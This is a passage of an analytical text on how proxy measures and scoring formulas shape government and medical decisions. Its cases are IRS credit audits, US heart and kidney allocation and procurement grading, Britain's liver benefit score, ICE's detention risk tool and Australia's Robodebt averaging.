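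The agency's records also make credit audits look more successful than they are. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that the IRS counts an audit as having corrected a return when the taxpayer fails to reply. Suppose 100 people receive audit letters. Forty do not reply, 20 reply and turn out to owe money, and 40 reply and prove their returns correct. The IRS would record that 40 per cent of the audits found nothing wrong, but among people who replied, the figure is 67 per cent. Because the IRS plans new audits partly from past results, GAO warned that it could select people who tend not to reply instead of people who owe tax. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely than others to reply.

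### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that early internal findings supported the conclusion that Black taxpayers might face higher audit rates. He said the agency was considering whether to select returns for broader tax problems rather than for wrongly claimed EITC. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the general findings. It promised substantially fewer postal audits of credits in the 2024 fiscal year. It had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live and was testing two alternative selection methods.

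The IRS cut EITC audits in fiscal year 2024, but TIGTA found in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) that the agency still needed to define its process for reducing the racial disparity. TIGTA said the IRS had developed and tested two new selection models but had no results yet. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

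Auditing fewer people narrows the racial gap in audit rates but does not correct the target used to select them. If the IRS had halved its Earned Income Tax Credit audits in 2014 and selected claimants in the same way, it would have audited 1.50 per cent of Black claimants and 0.52 per cent of others. The gap would have fallen from 1.96 to 0.98 percentage points, but Black claimants would still have been 2.9 times as likely as others to be audited.

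GAO also found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the Dependent Database's rules and filters, as FedScoop's *IRS’s AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias* reported. GAO recommended that the agency calculate success rates with and without the people who never replied. The IRS agreed and said in January 2025 that it would present these figures at a review that June, according to GAO's *Tax Enforcement*.

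Auditing the rich requires staff and money, and the IRS has lost much of both. It planned nearly 2.5 times as many audits of people with incomes above $400,000 for the 2024 fiscal year as it had started in an average recent year, according to Fox Rothschild's *IRS Increased Audits of High Income Individuals During FY2024* (2025). But by March 2025 Congress had cut the enforcement part of the agency's extra funding to $3.8 billion. Sahadi reports that just over a quarter of the agency's tax examiners and revenue agents had left by mid-2025. The IRS now uses more artificial intelligence to find suspicious returns, which could mean fewer audits of honest people but more audits by post.

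The pressure to police tax credits has also grown. The rate of improper payments for refundable credits rose from 21.9 per cent in 2024 to 26.5 per cent, or about $28.1 billion, in 2025 (Cohn 2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*). Hood (2026), in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest*, reported in September that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, while people on middle incomes were the least likely to be audited.

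## Allocating donated organs by formula

Unlike the IRS, the American transplant system publishes its formula for ranking patients. More than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, and a surgeon who gives a heart to one of them denies it to others who could have used it. If doctors made these choices privately, patients would have to trust that nobody had favoured the rich or well connected. Patients can hold doctors to a public formula, but hospitals can also use it to see how to move their patients up the list.

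### How the ranking works

Under a 1984 law, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the US rules for allocating donated organs. Local non-profit groups called organ procurement organisations find donors, recover the organs and offer them to patients through their hospitals. For each organ, software picks out patients with a compatible blood type and other matching traits, such as height and weight, according to a New York Times investigation that also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). The software then ranks these patients in a list called a match run, giving priority to those who are sicker, have waited longer or are nearby. For kidneys, waiting time counts most, but children also get extra priority, according to *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain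 and colleagues, 2026).

The formula ranks patients, and the procurement organisation is supposed to offer the organ to the first patient's doctor. If the doctor refuses it, for example because the donor was too old, the offer passes to the next patient on the list, and so on.

### Ranking heart patients by their treatment

The network wants hearts to go first to the patients most likely to die without one. Nobody can observe that risk directly, so the heart rules rely heavily on a proxy, the treatment a patient is receiving. Until 18 October 2018, the rules had three broad tiers, and most patients were in the top one, according to *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy*. The network then replaced the tiers with six statuses and tied the highest ones largely to the type of machine supporting the patient's circulation.

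Patients on either of two temporary devices gained priority. One is the intra-aortic balloon pump, a balloon that doctors thread into the body's main artery, where it inflates and deflates in time with the heartbeat. The other is extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which draws blood out of the body, adds oxygen and pumps it back. Stable patients with a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that lets many people live at home, moved down the ranking.

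Before the rule, doctors had little reason to attach an emergency machine to a patient who could manage without it, so the machine was a fair sign of urgency. But the doctor who chooses the machine also wants the patient to get a heart, which makes the rule vulnerable to adversarial Goodhart failure. As a safeguard, most patients in the top statuses must also have measurements or blood tests that show cardiogenic shock, meaning the heart pumps too little blood to keep other organs working.

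### What hospitals did next

After the rule changed, hospitals quickly made more use of the devices it favoured. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* reports that the share of recipients on ECMO at the time of transplant rose from 1.4 to 5.8 per cent. The odds that a recipient had a balloon pump rose more than fivefold. Use of both devices had been rising slightly for years before this jump. Fewer patients on the waiting list had the implanted pumps that now gave patients a lower rank.

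Doctors can also request an exception to give a patient a higher status when the patient doesn't meet the standard criteria, by arguing that the case is as urgent as others in that status. The network had hoped that more statuses would reduce the need for exceptions. Instead, exceptions rose to about 30 to 40 per cent of listings, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*. *Waitlist mortality risk (US-CRS score) distribution* reports that about 10,150 of 26,300 candidates (38.6 per cent) used exception requests between October 2018 and September 2024. Regional review boards denied fewer than 5 per cent of requests.

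The boards review requests retrospectively, so a patient can receive a heart before anyone has checked whether the exception was justified. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, a later version of the same study, recommends that boards review requests before they take effect.

### Gaming or proper treatment

The jump in balloon pumps shows that doctors responded to the rule, but not that they gamed it. Before 2018, a doctor might have given a failing patient an implanted pump and expected a long wait. Under the new rule, the same patient might do better with a balloon pump and a quick transplant. Doctors also have medical reasons to prefer balloon pumps. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review, notes that they can be inserted through an artery in the upper body, so that patients can walk and exercise while they wait. But it also mentions the suggestion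 that bias among doctors caused the rise in their use as a bridge to transplant, which it puts at more than 300 per cent.

A doctor who fits a pump only to raise a patient's rank is gaming the rule. The patient bears the risks of an invasive device, and somebody sicker may wait longer. If every hospital did this, the order of patients would be much the same, but more of them would be on pumps.

One way to look for gaming is to examine patients whom the device is unlikely to help. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* covers people with congenital heart disease or certain diseases that stiffen or thicken the heart muscle, who generally benefit little from the devices the rule favours. Most joined the list at status 4 but received their hearts at status 2, apparently because doctors had given them balloon pumps. This looks like gaming, but doctors may have been correcting a flaw in the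 rule, since people had worried that a ranking based on these devices would leave such patients behind. The patients waited less than before, and their short-term results after transplant did not change.

Researchers can also check whether patients with exceptions are as likely to die as others with the same status. *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests* cites studies in which patients with exceptions were significantly less likely to die while waiting, which suggests that some did not need the priority. Other studies found no clear difference, and Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues considered the question unsettled in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (2023).

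Deaths on the waiting list are hard to interpret because a transplant ends the wait. Suppose two groups of patients each face a 2 per cent risk of death per week. If one group waits a week and the other five weeks, about 2 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second will die waiting, although both were equally ill. A fair comparison has to allow for time spent waiting. Ideally it would also use measurements doctors took before choosing the device or requesting the exception.

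In May 2019 the network set up a national board to review non-standard exception requests for liver patients before the exceptions took effect. Approval rates fell significantly, but deaths on the waiting list did not rise, according to *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*. If the patients the board turned down had needed transplants as urgently as their doctors claimed, more of them should have died. Many of the earlier exceptions were therefore probably unnecessary, though the same may not be true for heart patients.

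If two hospitals' patients have similar test results, but one hospital requests exceptions for half its patients and the other for a tenth, the patients' health cannot explain the difference. Children's heart programmes used to vary widely in how often they obtained top-status exceptions, but they varied less after a single national board took over the reviews. Some of the earlier variation must therefore have come from hospitals' or reviewers' habits.

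### Deaths before and after a heart transplant

The 2018 rule seems to have helped urgent patients even though some hospitals probably gamed it. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival*, published in 2026, compares high-urgency patients before and after the change, excluding those on ECMO. After the change, fewer died or deteriorated while waiting, and survival three years after transplant stayed about the same. Better technology for stabilising very ill patients may explain part of the improvement.

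Gaming could also make the figures look better. Suppose 10 of 100 urgent patients die waiting. Hospitals then fit balloon pumps to 100 healthier patients, which gives them urgent status, and 2 of them die waiting. With 12 deaths among 200 patients, the urgent group's death rate has fallen from 10 to 6 per cent, although nobody has been saved. Healthier recipients would also tend to survive longer after surgery.

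*Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* gives some reason to doubt that this explains the whole improvement, since patients had more signs of severe illness after the change than before. But one of these signs was greater use of mechanical support, which the rule rewarded. Deaths among everyone on the list, including the patients who moved down, would be a better test of the rule than deaths in the top statuses alone.

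### Grading the organisations that recover organs

By 2020 Congress was criticising organ procurement organisations, which recover donated organs for transplant, for letting too many organs go to waste. In December 2020 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies these organisations, issued a rule under which it grades them on two measures. Mondaq's *Florida Court Upholds CMS Rule On Organ Procurement Organizations* (2026) describes these as the donation rate and the transplantation rate, both relative to the number of potential donors in an organisation's area. CMS estimates that number from death certificates.

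| Tier | Performance compared with other organisations | Result at the end of the four-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches the threshold for the top 25% | Automatic renewal |
| 2 | Reaches the median but not the top 25% | Must compete to keep its area |
| 3 | Falls below the median | Loses certification, but can appeal |

Grading may have helped increase the supply of organs. Procurement organisations sent more staff to hospitals to identify donors and recovered more organs from older or sicker people, and in 2024 the country performed a record 41,115 transplants. CMS says donation and transplantation rates have improved faster since the rule, according to Mondaq's *What Organ Procurement Organizations Need To Know About CMS's New Proposed Rule* (2026). The procurement organisations object that death certificates are unreliable, that the two measures overlap heavily and that the statistical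 method disadvantages larger organisations.

The grades also don't reflect where recipients rank on the match run, which matters to patients. A kidney raises the transplantation rate by the same amount whether it goes to the first person on the match run or the thousandth.

### Organs offered outside the list

Procurement organisations can bypass the ranking with an open offer, in which they choose a hospital and let it give the organ to any of its patients. Open offers are the usual form of what officials call allocation out of sequence. Allocation out of sequence rose from about 1 per cent in 2019 to about 18 per cent in 2024, according to *AOOS Workgroup Update* by Wilkerson (2025), who chairs the network's workgroup on the practice. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* gives a slightly higher starting figure of 1 in 45 transplanted organs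 in 2018. For kidneys from deceased donors, the 2024 figure was 22.6 per cent, or 4,595 transplants.

In one case, a kidney that was an excellent match for Marcus Edsall-Parr, a 15-year-old at the top of the list, went to a man 3,557 places lower. LifeGift, the organisation responsible, said it had acted in good faith. Over five years, more than 1,200 people died after getting close to the top of a list and being skipped, according to the investigation in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Some of their doctors might have refused the organs, but the doctors were not given the choice.

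Yu and colleagues found 4,313 donors from 2020 to 2024 whose first kidney went to a patient in the normal order and whose second went to a patient out of order. Because each pair came from the same donor, differences between donors cannot explain why organisations treated the two kidneys differently.

| | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
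| Median time already spent on dialysis | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |

The dialysis times cover only patients who had started dialysis. Recipients and their new kidneys survived about equally well in both groups. But organisations began skipping patients much earlier in the list. The median place at which they first skipped someone while placing the second kidney fell from 393 in 2020 to 28 in 2024, well short of the 100 places commonly used to define a hard-to-place kidney.

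### Avoiding waste or meeting the grade

Procurement organisations say they skip patients to save organs. Their trade association, AOPO, calls the practice a rescue pathway and says hospitals have reasons to avoid medically complicated organs. The government monitors how many of a hospital's transplant patients survive for a year, so a doctor who accepts a risky kidney may hurt the hospital's record. The procurement organisation gets no credit for a kidney that spoils while one doctor after another refuses it. An open offer suits both sides, because the organisation places the organ quickly and the hospital can choose a healthier patient. About 80 per cent of all donated hearts went to patients sick enough to be in hospital, compared with less than 40 per cent of hearts allocated outside the list.

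In 2024, 37 per cent of the kidneys placed outside the normal process were above average in quality, although a rescue pathway should mostly carry poor organs. Yu and colleagues found no sign that kidney quality or time pressure explained the decision to leave the list. However, their comparison is limited because kidneys from one donor are not identical. Of those placed out of order, 58 per cent were right kidneys, which have a shorter vein and can be harder to transplant. The study also includes only transplanted kidneys, so it cannot establish how many would otherwise have gone to waste.

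The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, argues in *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* that skipping patients has not prevented waste, because the number of unused organs rose as the practice spread. This is weak evidence because organisations were also recovering more organs from older and sicker donors, which would increase both refusals and open offers. Waste might have risen even more if everyone had followed the list.

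More recent figures weaken the case for skipping patients but do not settle it. In July 2025, 15 per cent of organs were allocated out of sequence, according to WORLD's *HHS releases public tool to crack down on out-of-order organ…*. The Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), an advocacy group, reports that the kidney discard rate fell by 7.2 per cent in 2025, its first improvement since at least 2020. If open offers had been saving many kidneys, discards would probably have risen as the practice declined. But fewer people donated after death that year, and organisations may have recovered fewer doubtful kidneys.

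The effect of the grades is also hard to isolate. Skipping began to increase in 2019 or early 2020, before CMS finished the grading rule, though organisations already knew that regulators wanted more transplants. Every organisation came under the rule at the same time, so there is no ungraded group to compare them with. In 2021 the network changed how it allocates kidneys over distance, which made placement more complicated.

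Convenience and money also played a part. Procurement organisations receive a set fee for each organ, so placing organs quickly reduces their staff costs. In South Carolina, former employees said that managers gave busy staff a spreadsheet of preferred doctors to call, although the organisation's chief executive said it was only for organs at risk of going to waste. Mid-America Transplant in St. Louis required open offers once a kidney had been outside the body for 12 hours, then cut the limit to eight hours and later six, although a kidney can last up to 48 hours on a pump. The grades may have given organisations a reason to place more organs, while these local practices made skipping the list routine.

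### Official action in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, HRSA (2025) told the network that federal rules did not let procurement organisations skip patients to avoid waste. A hospital could redirect an organ that the intended recipient could not use, but only if that particular organ would otherwise go to waste. HRSA ordered the network to ban offers made to hospitals instead of patients and to define what counts as an offer. In a follow-up letter in May, HRSA (2025) noted that organisations increasingly recorded skipped patients under the vague code "Other, specify", which makes the practice harder to track.

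The health department opened a public dashboard of out-of-sequence offers and transplants in August 2025 (HHS, 2025). HRSA also began producing compliance reports on all 55 procurement organisations (HRSA, *A Year in Review*, 2026) and paused work on a new allocation system until the network dealt with the problem.

By January 2026, the network's workgroup had drafted a faster procedure for kidneys that are hard to place. The OPTN board (2026) discussed letting several hospitals consider such a kidney at once, though the final choice would still follow the match run. This could save time without letting a hospital pick any patient it likes. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes another way to bring these organs back into the ranking, by giving nearby older patients priority for older kidneys.

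CMS has kept the grades. In its *Organ Procurement Organizations (OPOs) Conditions for Coverage Revisions* (2026), it claims that the number of high-performing organisations has doubled and the number of underperformers has fallen by more than half. Crowell & Moring's *D.C. District Court Upholds CMS’s 2020 Organ Procurement Rule* (2026) reports that federal courts in Florida and Washington, D.C., upheld the grading rule in autumn 2026, though an appeal and other lawsuits remain. CMS issued an updated rule on 3 November and expects 14 areas to fall in the bottom tier and 21 in the middle one, which would open all 35 to competition. The update adds no requirements on skipping the list, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026).

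Regulators have also acted on safety, which neither of the graded rates measures. In September 2025 the government decertified a Miami organisation over unsafe practices, errors and underperformance (Axios, *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny*, 2026). In August 2026 it moved to decertify Network for Hope, which serves parts of four states, over patient safety failures (Mukherjee, *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures*, 2026).

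### Britain's liver score

The United Kingdom allocates some livers by predicted benefit instead of by urgency alone. In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation for the health service, began offering livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. For patients on the ordinary waiting list, it uses a Transplant Benefit Score, according to *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The score estimates how much longer each patient would live with the available liver than without a transplant.

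Planners had first simulated several allocation methods. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* recounts that, in the simulations, ranking patients by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and produced the most years of life across the population. But the score counts survival only over the next five years, so it can miss most of what a young person would gain.

Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 62-year-old would live 2 years without one and 4.3 with one. The younger patient's score is 1.2 years and the older patient's is 2.3, so the older patient ranks first. Counting lifetime gains would reverse the order if the transplant would give the younger patient another 30 years and the older patient another 10. The five-year limit therefore puts younger patients at a disadvantage when they are likely to survive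 several years without a transplant, even if they have the most to gain in the long run.

A short limit is more practical because doctors can check a five-year forecast against results much sooner than a 30-year one. A lifetime count would also push many older patients down the list.

The health service judges its liver schemes by how long patients survive after joining the waiting list, not only after a transplant. This standard usefully counts people who die before they receive a liver. But average survival can improve while younger patients do worse, so the service would need to compare results by age to see whether the five-year limit is harming them.

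## The detention tool that stopped recommending release

In 2017, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, rewrote the software that advises its officers whom to detain. It told its field offices about the change but not the public. The American transplant network, by contrast, published its 2018 rule for ranking heart patients, and hospitals changed their treatment in response.

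Congress requires ICE to detain some of the people it arrests, such as those with certain criminal convictions. It lets ICE detain the others, set a bond, or release them without one while their deportation cases continue. Regulations require officers to make this decision individually for each person, based on whether the person is dangerous or likely to flee. An immigration judge can later overturn a decision to detain, but people may wait weeks or months for a hearing.

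### What the tool was for

ICE began using the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) nationwide in January 2013, after a government study of poor conditions in detention centres recommended such a tool. Its stated purpose was to limit detention to people who posed a real risk. Koulish and Calvo (*The Human Factor*, 2019) explain that the Obama administration expected ICE officers to favour detention and wanted the tool to nudge them towards leniency.

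Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, describe how the tool works. The software combines database records with the person's interview answers. It first checks whether the person has a special vulnerability, such as serious illness or pregnancy, and whether the law requires detention. It then adds up points for flight risk and for danger, which is based on the number, severity and dates of the person's crimes. The flight risk score originally depended on family ties, a stable address, permission to work and whether the person had a lawyer.

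The software converts each score into a low, medium or high rating and combines the two ratings. At first it could recommend release, detention with a bond of a stated amount, or detention without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. The officer agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision in every case.

The designers of the Public Safety Assessment calculated its weights from past cases. Evans and Koulish (2020) report in *Manipulating Risk* that they asked the government for the evidence behind the RCA's risk factors and weights, but received no documents explaining where these came from.

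### Rules that followed the officers

ICE changed the tool's rules many times. The main versions were:

| In use from | Main changes | Possible recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 | First national version | Release, bond, supervisor decides, detain without bond |
| Around January 2014 | New scoring, after supervisors disagreed with the tool | The same four |
| February 2015 | Date of entry dominates the flight score; some minor crimes count for more | Release, supervisor decides, detain without bond |
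| June 2017 | Harsher scoring of unlawful entry; fewer referrals to supervisors | Supervisor decides, detain without bond |

Some of these changes came from the way ICE evaluated the tool. According to Koulish and Evans, the agency judged the RCA by how often its staff overrode it. This is a bad proxy for quality. Suppose officers will detain 80 of every 100 people whatever the software recommends. If it recommends release for 50, officers will override it at least 30 times. If it recommends detention for everyone, they will override it only 20 times, so it will score better even though it no longer distinguishes between people.

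Koulish and Calvo examined 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. Officers disagreed more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones. The administration edited the rules to reduce disagreement, so the officers helped shape a tool that was supposed to restrain them. Evans and Koulish report that traits once counted as signs of low danger came to count as signs of moderate danger.

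In November 2014 President Obama announced that enforcement would concentrate on "felons, not families" and on recent arrivals. The 2015 version of the tool also reflected this policy. It gave so much weight to the date of entry that people who had entered unlawfully since the start of 2014 could no longer get a low flight-risk rating. The cut-off date came from the enforcement policy, not from a study of who absconds, though recent arrivals may well have fewer ties to the country. ICE also removed the bond recommendation, which the public did not know at the time.

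In the New York City area, ICE detained 60 per cent of the people eligible for release without bond in 2014 and 92 per cent in 2015. Among people rated low for both danger and flight risk, the share detained without bond rose from 35 per cent to about two-thirds.

### The change of 5 June 2017

After the 2017 change, the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and it made two-thirds fewer referrals. It recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases. An email to field offices on 6 June said all the tool's recommendations would now comply with President Trump's executive orders on immigration enforcement.

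ICE also appears to have changed the scores, according to *Petitioners’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce* by the New York plaintiffs' lawyers (Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020). Previously, unlawful entry before 2014 had added no points, while later unlawful entry had added 14. The new rules added 14 points for both, and 10 were enough for a high-risk rating. Someone who had crossed the border in 1998 and lived quietly since could therefore go from low to high risk when the rules changed.

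Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect by comparing decisions just before and just after the change. The people ICE arrested in the first days of June were probably much like those it arrested a week later, so a sudden jump in detention between the two groups suggests that the new software caused it. If officers' attitudes had gradually hardened, detention would have risen steadily both before and after the change. Hausman found that releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 to around 5 per cent of decisions.

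Before the tool stopped recommending release, ICE officers overrode its release recommendations well over half the time but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, rejected more than half of their tool's detention recommendations. After the change, ICE officers departed from detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release.

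An invented example that fits these findings shows how the tool could have so much influence on officers who often ignored it. Suppose that, out of 100 people, the old version recommends release for 10, refers 25 to a supervisor and recommends detention for 65. Staff release 4 of the 10, 6 of the 25 and none of the 65, so 10 people go free. The new version refers 8 people and recommends detention for 92. If supervisors release the same proportion of referred people as before, about 2 go free. If officers now override 3 per cent of the detention recommendations, about 3 more go free, for a total of about 5. In this example, the cut in referrals and the loss of the release recommendation each lead to about 4 fewer releases, although the loss of the release recommendation has attracted most of the attention.

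Hausman could not separate the effect of the new flight scores from that of the new recommendations. Officers who read in the email that the tool had changed to comply with the president's orders may also have taken the message itself as an instruction, and might have released fewer people even if the software had stayed the same. Judges who disagree with a score do not have to answer to the person who set it, but officers lack that independence, which Hausman suggests may explain why they so rarely overrode detention recommendations.

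### Whether practice changed before the software

Officers in New York had begun to oppose release months earlier. Koulish and Evans found that supervisors there overrode about 15 per cent of the tool's recommendations for people with a low danger rating in February 2017, and almost 40 per cent by May. The homeland security secretary had issued memos in February telling officers to treat all immigration violations alike. The override rate fell quickly in June, once the tool had stopped recommending release, so by ICE's own measure the tool had improved.

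According to Koulish and Calvo, disagreement had also risen as the 2016 election approached, from about 4 per cent to almost 14 per cent of cases, and the officers' union endorsed Trump during the campaign. The rules had not changed in that period, so the software cannot have caused the increase.

Most likely, the government's priorities changed first, some officers acted on them at once, and the new software then led the rest to do the same. Hausman would have found little or no drop if officers had already stopped releasing people by June. But overrides more than doubled in the preceding three months, which would not have happened if the software alone had caused the change. The New York increase comes from a single office, so it doesn't show how much practice had changed elsewhere.

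### The New York lawsuit

The New York Civil Liberties Union and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued ICE in February 2020. They accused its New York office of a secret "no-release policy", and Hausman supplied an analysis of the agency's records.

| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% |
| 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | Under 0.1% |
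| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The first row combines the years before and after the 2015 change, so the table exaggerates how much changed in June 2017. New York was already detaining 94 per cent of eligible people without bond in 2016, compared with 97 per cent in 2017.

The release rate for people rated low for both danger and flight risk is better evidence of a change under Trump. Koulish and Evans report that ICE released 30 to 40 per cent of this group after the February 2015 revision, but less than 5 per cent under Trump. The harsher scoring should have left only the safest people in the group, so its release rate should have risen.

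ICE replied that the policy did not exist. A senior official in the New York office said in a sworn statement that officers considered each case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with criminal convictions or pending charges. He added that more people across the country were missing their immigration hearings after release. This could explain a high overall detention rate, but not why the office detained nearly everyone its tool rated low risk.

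In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Hellerstein (2020) found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed. He ordered the office to stop using any practice stricter than those in place before 6 June 2017. Eight months later, ICE was still using the altered tool. Belsher and colleagues quote an ICE official who testified that the office had not tried to identify which practices had become stricter. The office had added a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons.

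The two sides settled in March 2022. ICE agreed to consider release in every case, train its officers and report to the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022). That summary mentions no requirement to restore the release recommendation. ICE still denied ever having had a no-release policy, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022).

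In 2025 Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement because the office's practices had not measurably changed. Newsday reported the release figures in the table's last row, which were even lower than those that prompted the lawsuit. The plaintiffs' lawyers counted one release and no bonds between January 2024 and February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Hellerstein ordered ICE to draw up a compliance plan with the lawyers and extended the monitoring by a day for every day the agency failed to comply (The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* page still listed the case as ongoing in July 2026.

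Most of the period from March 2022 to February 2025 fell under President Biden, so near-total detention continued after the administration that removed the release recommendation had left office. The office releases only about one person in a hundred, so it makes little use of the risk rating, whatever the software recommends. The figures don't distinguish the tool's influence from the office's habits, and the mix of people arrested may also have changed. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, arrests in the New York region nearly tripled compared with the preceding five months.

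Detention also has to be judged by whether it prevented crimes or missed hearings, which release rates don't measure. Immigration judges' later decisions provide a rough check. The judges granted bond to about 40 per cent of the people ICE had detained, according to the complaint as reported by The Intercept. Judges and officers may weigh the risks differently, but this suggests that many people spent weeks in jail unnecessarily. Evans and Koulish put the cost at $208 per person per night, or more than $6,000 for a month's wait.

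### A new goal without an announcement

The risk scores in Green and Chen's experiment may have shifted participants' priorities without anyone planning or noticing it. At ICE, managers deliberately changed the tool's recommendations to fit a new policy and told officers why. People outside the agency, including the immigrants themselves, did not know. ICE withheld the risk ratings from the immigrants and the tool's results from the immigration judges who reviewed its decisions.

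The two problems require different evidence. An experiment like Green and Chen's can test whether a score changes officers' priorities, but it would not reveal that managers had rewritten the recommendations the year before. Checking whether officers followed the tool would not reveal this either, since ICE officers followed its detention recommendations almost perfectly. Even a test of the ratings' accuracy could miss the change. An outsider would need to compare successive versions of the rules, and reformers propose disclosing such changes as one safeguard. Evans and Koulish began requesting the rules in 2014 and obtained them only after suing.

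American law lets an agency change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives reasons. The executive orders were public, but they did not announce that the tool would stop recommending release even for people it rated low risk. In the New York case, ICE never argued that such a policy was lawful. It had made the change in software and denied that any policy existed, so the plaintiffs first had to use detention statistics to prove that there was one.

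## Automated welfare debts in Australia and Michigan

ICE's software only made recommendations to officers, who made the decision. In the 2010s the governments of Australia and the US state of Michigan used software to accuse people of taking benefits they were not entitled to, often without an official checking the accusation. Both systems used the same shortcut, which treated a person's earnings over a long period as if they had been earned evenly.

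Australia's scheme, widely known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. As a result, much more is known about what officials wanted from Robodebt than about the motives behind most such systems. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

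### From fortnightly pay to a yearly average

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they actually earn each fortnight, so that people get support when they need it. Someone who works for half the year and then loses the job can claim for the other half. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits. The Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy.

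Employers also reported earnings to the tax office, but they could give a single total for the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of records for years. Its officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply detailed pay records. Staff occasionally averaged a person's income, but according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023), they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the earnings were steady.

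Under Robodebt, DHS sent the recipient a letter asking them to explain the discrepancy online. If the person did not reply, could not disprove the tax office's figure or agreed with it, the software divided that figure by the number of fortnights in the period the employer had given and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If that income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded a debt, often with a 10 per cent penalty.

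Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefit. They report everything correctly and owe nothing. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If the income test ignores the first A$100 and withdraws half of the rest, the software calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the 10% penalty.

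If this person logged on and saw the employer's name and the A$26,000 total, they would probably confirm it, because it was true. Confirming it would create the debt, and the Royal Commission found that the website gave no warning of this. If the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, the software would have averaged the pay over only the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. A person could therefore owe thousands of dollars because a former employer had filled in a form carelessly.

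A yearly average is a reasonable estimate of fortnightly income for someone with a steady salary, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote a report for the inquiry, points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging suits students especially badly because the academic and tax years do not coincide. The scheme searched for discrepancies between the two sets of records, and someone who worked for part of the year and claimed benefits for the rest would show a large one without having done anything wrong. It therefore tended to select the people for whom averaging worked worst.

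DHS had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. Some of the differences may have been small, but an agency that has to prove each debt can't ignore an error rate that high.

### How the promised savings shaped the design

The Liberal-National Coalition won the 2013 election after promising to control the budget and reduce debt. Staff in the DHS compliance branch came under growing pressure to carry out more reviews, and in June 2014 they proposed using averaging more widely. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister that December, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

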